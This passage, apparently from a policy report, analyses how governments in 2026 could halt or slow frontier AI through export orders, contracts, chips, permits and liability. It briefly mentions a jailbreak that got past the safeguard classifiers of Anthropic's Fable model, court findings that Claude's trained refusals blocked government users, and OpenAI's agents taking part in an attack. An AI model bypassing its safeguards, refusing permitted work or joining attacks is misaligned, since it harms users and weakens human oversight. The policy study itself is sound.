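The main federal documents on frontier models do not bind developers. In Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, President Trump told officials to design a voluntary system for looking at powerful models early. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic spying and cyber defence, uses classified tests of models' hacking abilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, according to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

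The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing for developing or releasing a model. Officials therefore cannot cite that section to require a licence, but the order does not prohibit licensing, and agencies keep any powers they already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used its powers over exports against two Anthropic models.

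A voluntary request from the government can also be hard to refuse. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned clients in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that companies might come to feel obliged to follow the voluntary arrangements. Later that month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. Perez reports that OpenAI complied under protest and that the government's leverage came from voluntary testing agreements. So the government can sometimes get a delay without the authority to order one, at least from a company that wants to stay on good terms with it.

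Outsiders have had trouble judging how the system works because the administration kept the framework confidential. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to publish it (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). Secrecy makes sense for the hacking tests, since publishing them would help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. It is harder to justify for the rules that set which companies give access, to whom and for how long.

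The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. It asks each company for four layers of oversight:

1. Controls on its models during training and deployment, including measures to stop them from hacking other systems.
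2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. A board committee that receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord's first layer covers training, which most of the statutes do not regulate. But the accord names no government auditor and no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and it contains nothing about halting a model. If an auditor told a board during a training run that the controls had failed, the board would be expected to address the problem, but it could do so without pausing the run, and no official could overrule it. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, its steps may one day belong in law.

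### How rare binding stop powers are

Perez surveyed forty AI instruments, including statutes, executive documents, technical standards and companies' own safety policies. He looked for any binding provision that let a public authority order a halt, obliged a private party to carry out a halt, or required developers to build in the means of stopping. Seven had such a provision: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese rules, two South Korean laws and Vietnam's AI law.

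Most of these provisions would do little to help a government slow research. The Chinese rules let regulators suspend a service, mainly to control the information it produces. Regulators can usually do this only in serious cases or after a provider has refused to correct a problem. South Korea lets the head of any central government agency request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. Vietnam's authorities can require a company to suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but it doesn't give public officials the right to use it.

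Only the EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall a model is aimed at the general-purpose model that all these services run on. Promises to delay development appear in non-binding documents, such as company policies. Perez also found no instrument in force that covers the servers a system runs on, the chips or the electricity supply, which are the obvious things to shut off to stop a training run.

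The count of seven in forty does not measure how much of the industry is subject to a stop power, because a company policy and a regulation covering 27 countries each count as one instrument. Perez also left out laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, and his list does not cover general powers like export controls. The June order against Anthropic came from a general power of this kind. His survey is good evidence that few AI-specific laws deal with stopping, but it can't show that governments have no other way to stop a company.

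### What stopped harmful AI systems in practice

Perez also studied how often anyone stopped an AI system that was causing harm. He used the AI Incident Database, a non-profit's public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify the other 1,400. He then removed 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

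In 972 of the 1,213 incidents, or about 80 per cent, nobody and nothing stopped the system. Perez did not count withdrawing a product after the harm was complete as stopping it. In 76 of the other 241 incidents, the company decided to stop the system, as when Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016. Government orders stopped the system in 58 incidents, courts in 41, platforms or cloud providers in 34, and automatic cutoffs inside the system in 32.

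When an activity requires a permit, regulators can stop it by suspending the permit. In 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the driverless-testing permit of Pony.ai, a self-driving car company. Frontier AI developers don't need a permit to start a training run, so regulators can't stop one this way.

Perez also classified what was missing in the 632 incidents where a stop would have been possible but nobody had the means to make it. In 506 of them, the missing element was legal authority or an institution to use it, and in the other 126 it was technology. This split depends heavily on how he coded deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms. He counted them as legal failures, even though he accepts that nobody can reliably screen for such content in advance. Giving that difficulty more weight would move many cases to the technical side and weaken the evidence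 that legislators could fix most of the problem.

The pattern also reverses for AI agents, which are more relevant to frontier AI. Among systems that pursued a goal over several steps with little supervision, the missing element was technical in 30 of 35 cases. However, 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so even this result is weak evidence about the systems frontier developers are building.

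Perez's use of language models as coders is less of a concern because he measured their disagreements and resolved them under rules he had fixed before settling the full set. The models agreed on what stopped the system in 80 per cent of cases, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, since most incidents had the same answer. Two coders who each wrote "no stop" at random four times in five would both write it 64 per cent of the time.

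Perez therefore also reports Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.46 for what stopped the system and 0.32 for whether a stop had been feasible, although it tends to be low when one answer dominates. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed five, so the two models sometimes made the same mistake. The finding that most systems kept running is still fairly safe, because resolving the disputed cases the other way would raise the share that kept running from 80 to about 86 per cent.

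The bigger limitation is that the database collects reports of things that went wrong with deployed AI systems. It probably misses many harms that somebody quietly prevented, and it would not include a reckless training run that ended without an accident or that a government stopped in time. The 80 per cent figure therefore shows that people often lack or don't use the means to stop AI products already causing harm, but it is not an estimate of how often a government would fail to stop research.

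### The regulators' money and staff

The US testing centre is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave it $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to a letter from House members that ARI (2026) published. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts the centre's existing budget at $11 million, so the often-quoted figure of about $10 million a year is right. IFP, a think tank that wants the centre to grow, puts its operating budget at $15 million and considers that too little.

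The administration wants to expand CAISI while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes overall. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows a planned increase in CAISI's budget to $28 million in the 2027 fiscal year, while the budget submission gives $27 million. The extra money would pay for 34 posts, including two senior specialists in offensive hacking. NIST's entire AI programme, which includes CAISI, had 93 posts in 2026. The best-paid new scientists would earn about $169,000 a year, and a frontier developer can offer an experienced researcher several times that.

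NIST expected CAISI to publish four rapid evaluations of frontier models in 2027 on its existing budget, or eight with the increase. The centre also runs tests it does not publish, and the NSA, whose budget is secret, has the leading role under Trump's executive order. The federal government therefore has more expertise than CAISI's budget suggests, especially in hacking. It has much less reason to build expertise in inspecting training runs, because no law directs it to.

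The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but only some of them work on the safety of frontier models. Others promote AI research and help businesses adopt the technology. The safety staff have to check the documents of some of the world's richest companies, run or commission evaluations, and defend the results in court. Fines go to the EU budget and do not pay for more inspectors.

The UK AI Security Institute is the best funded of the three for testing. In 2025 it had about £66 million a year, roughly eight times CAISI's budget, and more than 100 technical staff. It has tested leading American models before their release, and developers have fixed weaknesses it found. But the United Kingdom had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, according to Perez. The institute works by agreement with the companies, so a developer that disliked its findings could withhold its next model without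 breaking any AI law.

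## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, rather than an AI law, to take two of the world's most capable AI models off the market. Export controls are the rules on which goods and technology may leave the country or reach foreigners. Anthropic obeyed within hours, and no court decided whether the order was lawful.

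### Eighteen days offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Like their successors, they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend software and infrastructure. Fable was the public version, and Anthropic protected it with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look dangerous.

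Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak"), and the government learned of it. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused, according to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had offered only verbal evidence.

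A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The department threatened criminal charges if Anthropic disobeyed, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality that quickly, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed available.

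More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent him twelve questions about his legal basis, his evidence and his criteria for restoring access (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They asked for answers by 26 June.

That day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It let the company provide Mythos to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign staff, but kept the restrictions on Fable. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

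Anthropic made several concessions. It trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt reports of serious jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing and research. Some of this continued existing work.

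### How serious the bypass was

Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic first said that someone had asked Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and that Fable had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. In a fuller account on 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, withdrawing Fable denied attackers very little. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they covered the examples in Amazon's report, which may not show everything the technique could unlock.

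The government has published no evidence for its view. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the department's testing centre, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would be awkward for the government, because the old safeguards were still in place when Lutnick sent his letter.

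On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case. Officials may have known something they could not publish. One single-source report suggested they feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic says nobody raised this concern with it.

The two sides may also have disagreed about what would justify a restriction. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes two tests. An incremental-risk test allows controls only on a model that lets an adversary do something the adversary could not already do with other tools. A capability-based test allows controls on any model with a dangerous ability, even if rival models have it too.

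Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is a strong defence under the incremental-risk test but irrelevant under the capability-based test. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the capability-based test, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread. But officials could use that test to block almost any release, since nearly every frontier model has some ability they could call dangerous. The department never said publicly which test it had applied.

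### The "is informed" letter

BIS normally controls an item by publishing a rule that applies to every exporter. It can also send an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for a named item, and the requirement takes effect immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually to particular customers. The letter to Anthropic was broader, covering every foreign national.

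Lutnick cited two legal provisions:

1. 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the department set interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
2. 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), a regulation, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence" use or user in certain countries, including China and Russia.

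The regulation is a poor match for a worldwide order. A Canadian lawyer using Fable to draft contracts and a Chinese intelligence officer both needed a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence. But the firm knows of no precedent for using that concern to restrict every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose.

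The House members asked whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that they said section 4817(b)(2) required before it could treat the models as an emerging technology. Kessler testified that the order had no interagency review and that "is informed" letters do not need one. The State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, therefore did not have to approve a decision that took a product away from hundreds of millions of people.

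### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The deemed-export rule, 15 C.F.R. 734.13(b), treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a company in California lets an Indian engineer on a work visa open a file of controlled chip designs, it has exported those designs to India. US citizens and permanent residents are not foreign persons under the rule.

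A Fable user's prompt travels to a data centre, where the model computes a reply, and only the reply comes back. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is probably not a release, because the user sees none of the model's weights, design or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. In three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the agency also treated remote use of software as outside export controls. Mayer Brown notes that all three were still on the agency's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

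The government's best reply is that users can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of copying its models' abilities this way, so access can give away some of what the weights contain. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with great effort, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. A judge might still see a difference if distillation gives a rival most of a model's value at a small part of its cost.

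Rozenshtein separates three things that the department might have been trying to control:

| Target of the control | Foreigners affected | Fit with export law |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Staff who handle them, and anyone abroad who receives a copy | Good |
| Dangerous outputs | Users who would receive them | Arguable |
| All access to the model | Every user | Doubtful |

The argument about outputs depends on the regulations' definition of "technology", which includes information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. A reply that explained how to build a controlled hacking tool might meet that definition, but a holiday itinerary would not. The argument therefore supports blocking particular answers more easily than blocking the whole model.

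Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while the *Harvard Law Review* essay called the order's legal backing "novel and uncertain". They disagree less than those phrases suggest. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, and he too thought it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export. His argument works best for an order that controls only weights or specified outputs. Lutnick's letter instead named the two models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone develop. The essay is therefore the better guide to Lutnick's order, because Rozenshtein's argument fits a narrower order that Lutnick could have sent instead.

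### The lawsuit and the Remote Access Security Act

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The legal software company had employees in Canada and had built its product on Fable. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other claims, that the department had exceeded its powers under the 2018 act.

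Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), one of Legion's lawyers says companies that build on American AI still face "the same threat of arbitrary disruption". No judge ruled on the government's theory, so the department can rely on it again. Courts sometimes decide a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur, but a party has to keep pursuing the case.

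Congress already had a bill that would settle part of the question, the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026), it would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as their export. The bill's main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from using the cloud to access American chips they are not allowed to buy. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* adds that the power would apply where use of an item could pose "a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy.

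Critics of the June order cite the Remote Access Security Act as evidence that BIS lacks this authority now, since Congress would hardly need to grant a power the agency already had. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt. The bill was still pending on 25 June, when FDD Action's *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026) endorsed it, and it will lapse in January if the Senate has not passed it by then. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the bill could change how BIS interprets its powers over AI models. But it concerns access by foreigners, so it would not help a government stop Americans from training a model in the United States.

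### OpenAI's delay of GPT-5.6

The government delayed another model that month without issuing an order. Before launching GPT-5.6, OpenAI showed officials what the model could do. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly relented on Mythos, OpenAI announced that it would release the model first to a small group of partners, as the government had requested, and that it had shared their names with the government. In a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, OpenAI called this a "short-term step". The general release followed on 9 July.

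Neither a statute nor Executive Order 14409 required OpenAI to wait. According to Perez, the government's influence came from a voluntary testing agreement that OpenAI signed with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. Anthropic signed one at the same time, and Google, Microsoft and xAI had similar arrangements by May 2026.

OpenAI complained that reviews of this kind were not sustainable, but it waited. The request kept GPT-5.6 from the general public for about two weeks, almost as long as the order kept Fable offline. The two cases are connected, because OpenAI agreed to the delay while Anthropic's models were under an order. Companies are more likely to cooperate voluntarily when they have just seen what may happen to one that refuses. A congressman later asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at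 our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### What the order reached

In June the Commerce Department was able to make Anthropic comply, though its legal authority to do so was doubtful. It didn't need inspectors, because Anthropic switched the models off itself and millions of customers could see that it had. Amazon's researchers had already found the problem, so the department didn't have to. Anthropic also had good reasons to obey the order before disputing it. It risked prosecution, it was already fighting the Pentagon in court, and its chief executive had just called for the government to have the power to block unsafe models.

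The order had very little effect on research. It set no limit on training runs or experiments, and American staff could lawfully keep using both models. Anthropic could even have moved the chips that had been serving Fable's customers to research. The main burden on research was that, for two weeks, foreign employees could not lawfully use the models. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the weakness that worried the government.

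The June order is therefore a weak precedent for slowing frontier research, but a much stronger one for controlling releases. A developer that fears a sudden order to withdraw a model has reason to show the government its next model early and wait for a reply. It also has some reason to use the model internally for longer before selling it, which would leave the public with less information about the most capable systems.

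### If the facts had been different

If Anthropic had used the model only for its own research, the legal case for an order would have been stronger in one respect, because giving a foreign employee the weights probably is a release of technology. An order could then have slowed research by excluding foreign scientists, on whom American developers depend heavily. But citizens and permanent residents could have continued the work, and so could the company's AI agents, which have no nationality. Amazon's researchers could test Fable because it was on sale. If it had not been, the government would also have had trouble learning about the danger.

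Anthropic shut Fable down worldwide because it could not sort its users by nationality. If it had been able to, Fable would have stayed available to Americans, so developers now have a reason to build identity checks. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need internal controls for checking nationality. A developer with such controls could obey the same letter by cutting off only its foreign customers. That would reduce its revenue without removing the danger, since an American criminal could also use the jailbreak and a foreign spy could borrow an American's account. The government would need power over domestic use to take a model away from everyone, and export law does not provide that power.

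A company that refused to comply would face more serious risks. Wilfully violating an export-control order is a crime, according to a Justice Department filing in another case, and the 2018 act allows prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals. Few executives would accept that risk to keep one product on sale. It would be safer to switch the model off, sue, and ask a judge to suspend the order quickly.

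The company would have a reasonable chance of winning on the question of access, because judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. But the 2018 act exempts most export-control decisions from the usual procedure for challenging federal agencies, so the company would have to show that the department had gone beyond the statute altogether or violated the Constitution. Judges are also reluctant to second-guess the executive branch on national security, especially when some of the evidence is classified. Even if the company won, the department could send a narrower letter about the weights the next day.

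An order would have had the least effect if Fable's weights had already been public. Export regulations generally do not cover published information and software. According to the *Harvard Law Review* essay, Anthropic could plausibly have used that exception even for Fable, though the argument is harder to make for a model that people could use but not download. If the weights had been public, Anthropic could have removed its own copy and closed its service, but anyone who had downloaded the model could have kept running it. Anthropic also could not have made those users install the improved classifier.

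## Pressure through contracts, chips, electricity and liability

Governments can pressure AI developers without an AI law because they buy the developers' products, control trade in chips, issue permits for data centres and run the courts where people sue. In 2026 the US government used its buying power against Anthropic to get wider military use of Claude, not to slow research. Chips and electricity are better suited to slowing research because training requires both. But most existing powers over them restrict only future capacity, so developers can keep training on the machines they already have.

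### The Pentagon's demand

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its public ones. For example, they allowed offensive hacking. But they prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person's approval.

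That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

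On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to remove its restrictions on Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

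Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The department then issued formal designations under two procurement laws. According to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), no American company had publicly received such a designation under these laws before.

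### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designations separately. One was based on 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers military information systems and defines the risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended that designation and the two announcements, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim.

The government's whole case was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth made their announcements. In it, the government warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism.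 Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair hearing. She also found that the statute gave Hegseth no authority to order contractors to boycott the company.

Government lawyers had already backed away from the boycott by telling the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

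The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

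Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied on the fact that Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some tasks. Those refusals had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Katsas concluded that the Pentagon could therefore reasonably fear that Claude would fail in a critical defence system. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted over a contract term, not to punish Anthropic for its views on regulation.

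The two rulings apply different statutes, and the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that, in the majority's view, the 2018 act does not require a bad motive on the supplier's part. But the rulings are hard to reconcile on the facts. Lin found that the military restrictions existed only in the contract and that the department tests each new model before using it. The refusals she discussed involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

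The majority's reasoning could also apply to almost any AI supplier, because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson objected in her dissent that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or risk the label, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. She thought Congress meant to stop threats such as foreign sabotage. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly criticises the court for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. Their reading seems better, since the department could have protected itself by buying from someone else.

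Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now the Pentagon and its contractors cannot use Claude for the department's work, but other federal agencies can.

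### What buying power can do

Anthropic lost military business but kept its two restrictions. It told the California court that the measures together could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers had asked about the risks of dealing with it. Yet the label did not cut Anthropic off from the capital that pays for training. Investors put $81.3 billion into its share offering in November, the largest ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

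The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had called Anthropic a security risk, began using Mythos in April, according to news reports that Lin cited.

If Anthropic had given in, its research would have continued at the same speed, and it would have had a bigger customer. A government that wanted to slow research could instead put a limit on training into its contracts within weeks, but developers could turn those contracts down. The $200 million agreement was worth less than a leading model costs to develop.

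Hegseth's boycott was far more dangerous to Anthropic. Amazon and Google supply much of its computing power, and both sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, his announcement would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military, which could have stopped Anthropic's training. The boycott is also the measure with the weakest legal basis, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling did not revive it.

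### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. It gives the president three powers that matter here:

1. Priority: a company must accept the government's orders and fill them before anyone else's.
2. Allocation: the government can direct materials, services and facilities to national defence.
3. Information: the government can demand facts about an industry. Biden's order on reporting large training runs relied on this power.

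Hegseth never carried out his threat, so no court has ruled on it. The priority power is best suited to orders for products a company already sells. Commerce Department regulations let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply a version of Claude without the restrictions. That argument is stronger against a demand to retrain the model than against a demand to delete two lines from a contract.

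The allocation power comes closest to an order to stop. Under the regulations, an allocation order can require a company to reduce or halt production, or prohibit it from using particular facilities. The 1942 order that closed the gold mines used a similar wartime power. A president could try to use the allocation power to take chips from a commercial training run and assign them to the military.

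A pause on all frontier training for safety's sake would be much harder to justify under the Defense Production Act. The president would have to show that the pause promoted national defence, and the courts would probably ask whether Congress meant a law about boosting production to cover it. The government has rarely used the act's allocation power since the Cold War. Congress also has to renew most of the act every few years, so a president could not count on it for a long pause.

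### Who gets the chips

The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used for frontier training, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all of them. Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department has used export controls to limit which chips Chinese companies can buy. In 2024 the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek said the chip restrictions were a bigger problem for his company than money. DeepSeek still released a model in January 2025 that came close to the best American ones. The controls seem to have made training harder for Chinese developers without stopping it.

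Export controls do not apply to an American developer buying chips for an American data centre, because it isn't exporting anything. To ration chips at home, a president would need the allocation power or control over imports. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security, and in 1976 the Supreme Court upheld fees on imported oil under it. Since most advanced chips come from Taiwan, an import quota could affect every American developer at once. But the president would have to argue that importing chips the military wants threatens national security. No president has tried this to slow AI research, and recent administrations have worked to increase the American chip supply.

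### Land, permits and the grid

Cities and counties decide what developers may build, while states regulate utilities and issue many environmental permits. They can use these powers without a new AI law. In August 2026 Texas, one of the industry's favourite locations, paused approvals of data centres, and in November dozens of cities voted for restrictions. These measures affect training only indirectly, by limiting where developers can put their next chips.

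Limits on new data centres usually leave existing sites running. In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator tightened its rules on connecting data centres, and the grid operator almost stopped accepting new ones around Dublin. Data centres' share of the country's electricity use still rose from 14 per cent that year to 21 per cent in 2023, because companies kept filling sites that already had permission. Limits can also push construction abroad. When Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, companies built many across the border in Malaysia.

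xAI showed in Memphis how a developer can get ahead of the permit system. It began training in 2024 in a converted factory, using gas turbines to supplement power from the grid. Residents and environmental groups objected that the turbines had no air-pollution permits. The county approved 15 of them in July 2025, after xAI had already trained and released a new model there.

A 2025 Texas law goes further than most by letting the grid operator make large data centres that connect after that year cut their power use in an emergency. This can affect computers that are already running, but only a shortage of electricity counts as an emergency, not a dangerous training run.

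### Lawsuits, insurance and the Federal Trade Commission

Liability law makes companies pay for harm they cause, which can change their behavior without an order to stop. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month. The lawsuit put pressure on the product but had no visible effect on research. An EU directive that treats software as a product will make such claims easier for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

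Copyright cases bear more directly on training. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so Anthropic could keep training on other data. A few days before the settlement amount became public, the company had announced that it had raised $13 billion from investors.

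Liability is poorly suited to slowing research that has not yet hurt anyone. A model that stays inside the company has few potential victims, and lawsuits cannot fully compensate people for a catastrophe that destroys the courts or costs far more than the company owns. Compulsory insurance could make developers pay for some of that risk in advance. American nuclear plants must carry liability insurance to operate. If AI developers had to do the same, an insurer could refuse to cover a training run it considered too dangerous. No such requirement applies to frontier developers, and creating one would take a new law.

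The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, which could include a developer exaggerating how safe its models are. The FTC has also made companies destroy models. In 2021 it required Everalbum, a photo app company, to delete facial-recognition algorithms built from users' photos without proper consent. A similar order could force a developer to delete a finished frontier model, but the FTC would first have to tie the model to a violation.

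On 30 September 2026 Reuters reported that an FTC official had confirmed an industry-wide inquiry covering Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories. Axios reported that the inquiry concerned AI safety and had begun before OpenAI disclosed its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. An inquiry can make companies hand over documents, which would help a government that knows little about their training runs, but it does not make them stop training. The commission also shows little sign of wanting a slowdown, since one of its officials has said that the country must win the race to superintelligence.

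### Public ownership

A government that owned a developer could slow its research by telling the managers to do so. Chesterman counts power over firms themselves among the formidable powers that states keep. The US government took over the railways during the First World War and ran them for just over two years. It has also bought shares in technology companies in peacetime, including about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, though a stake that size does not give it control.

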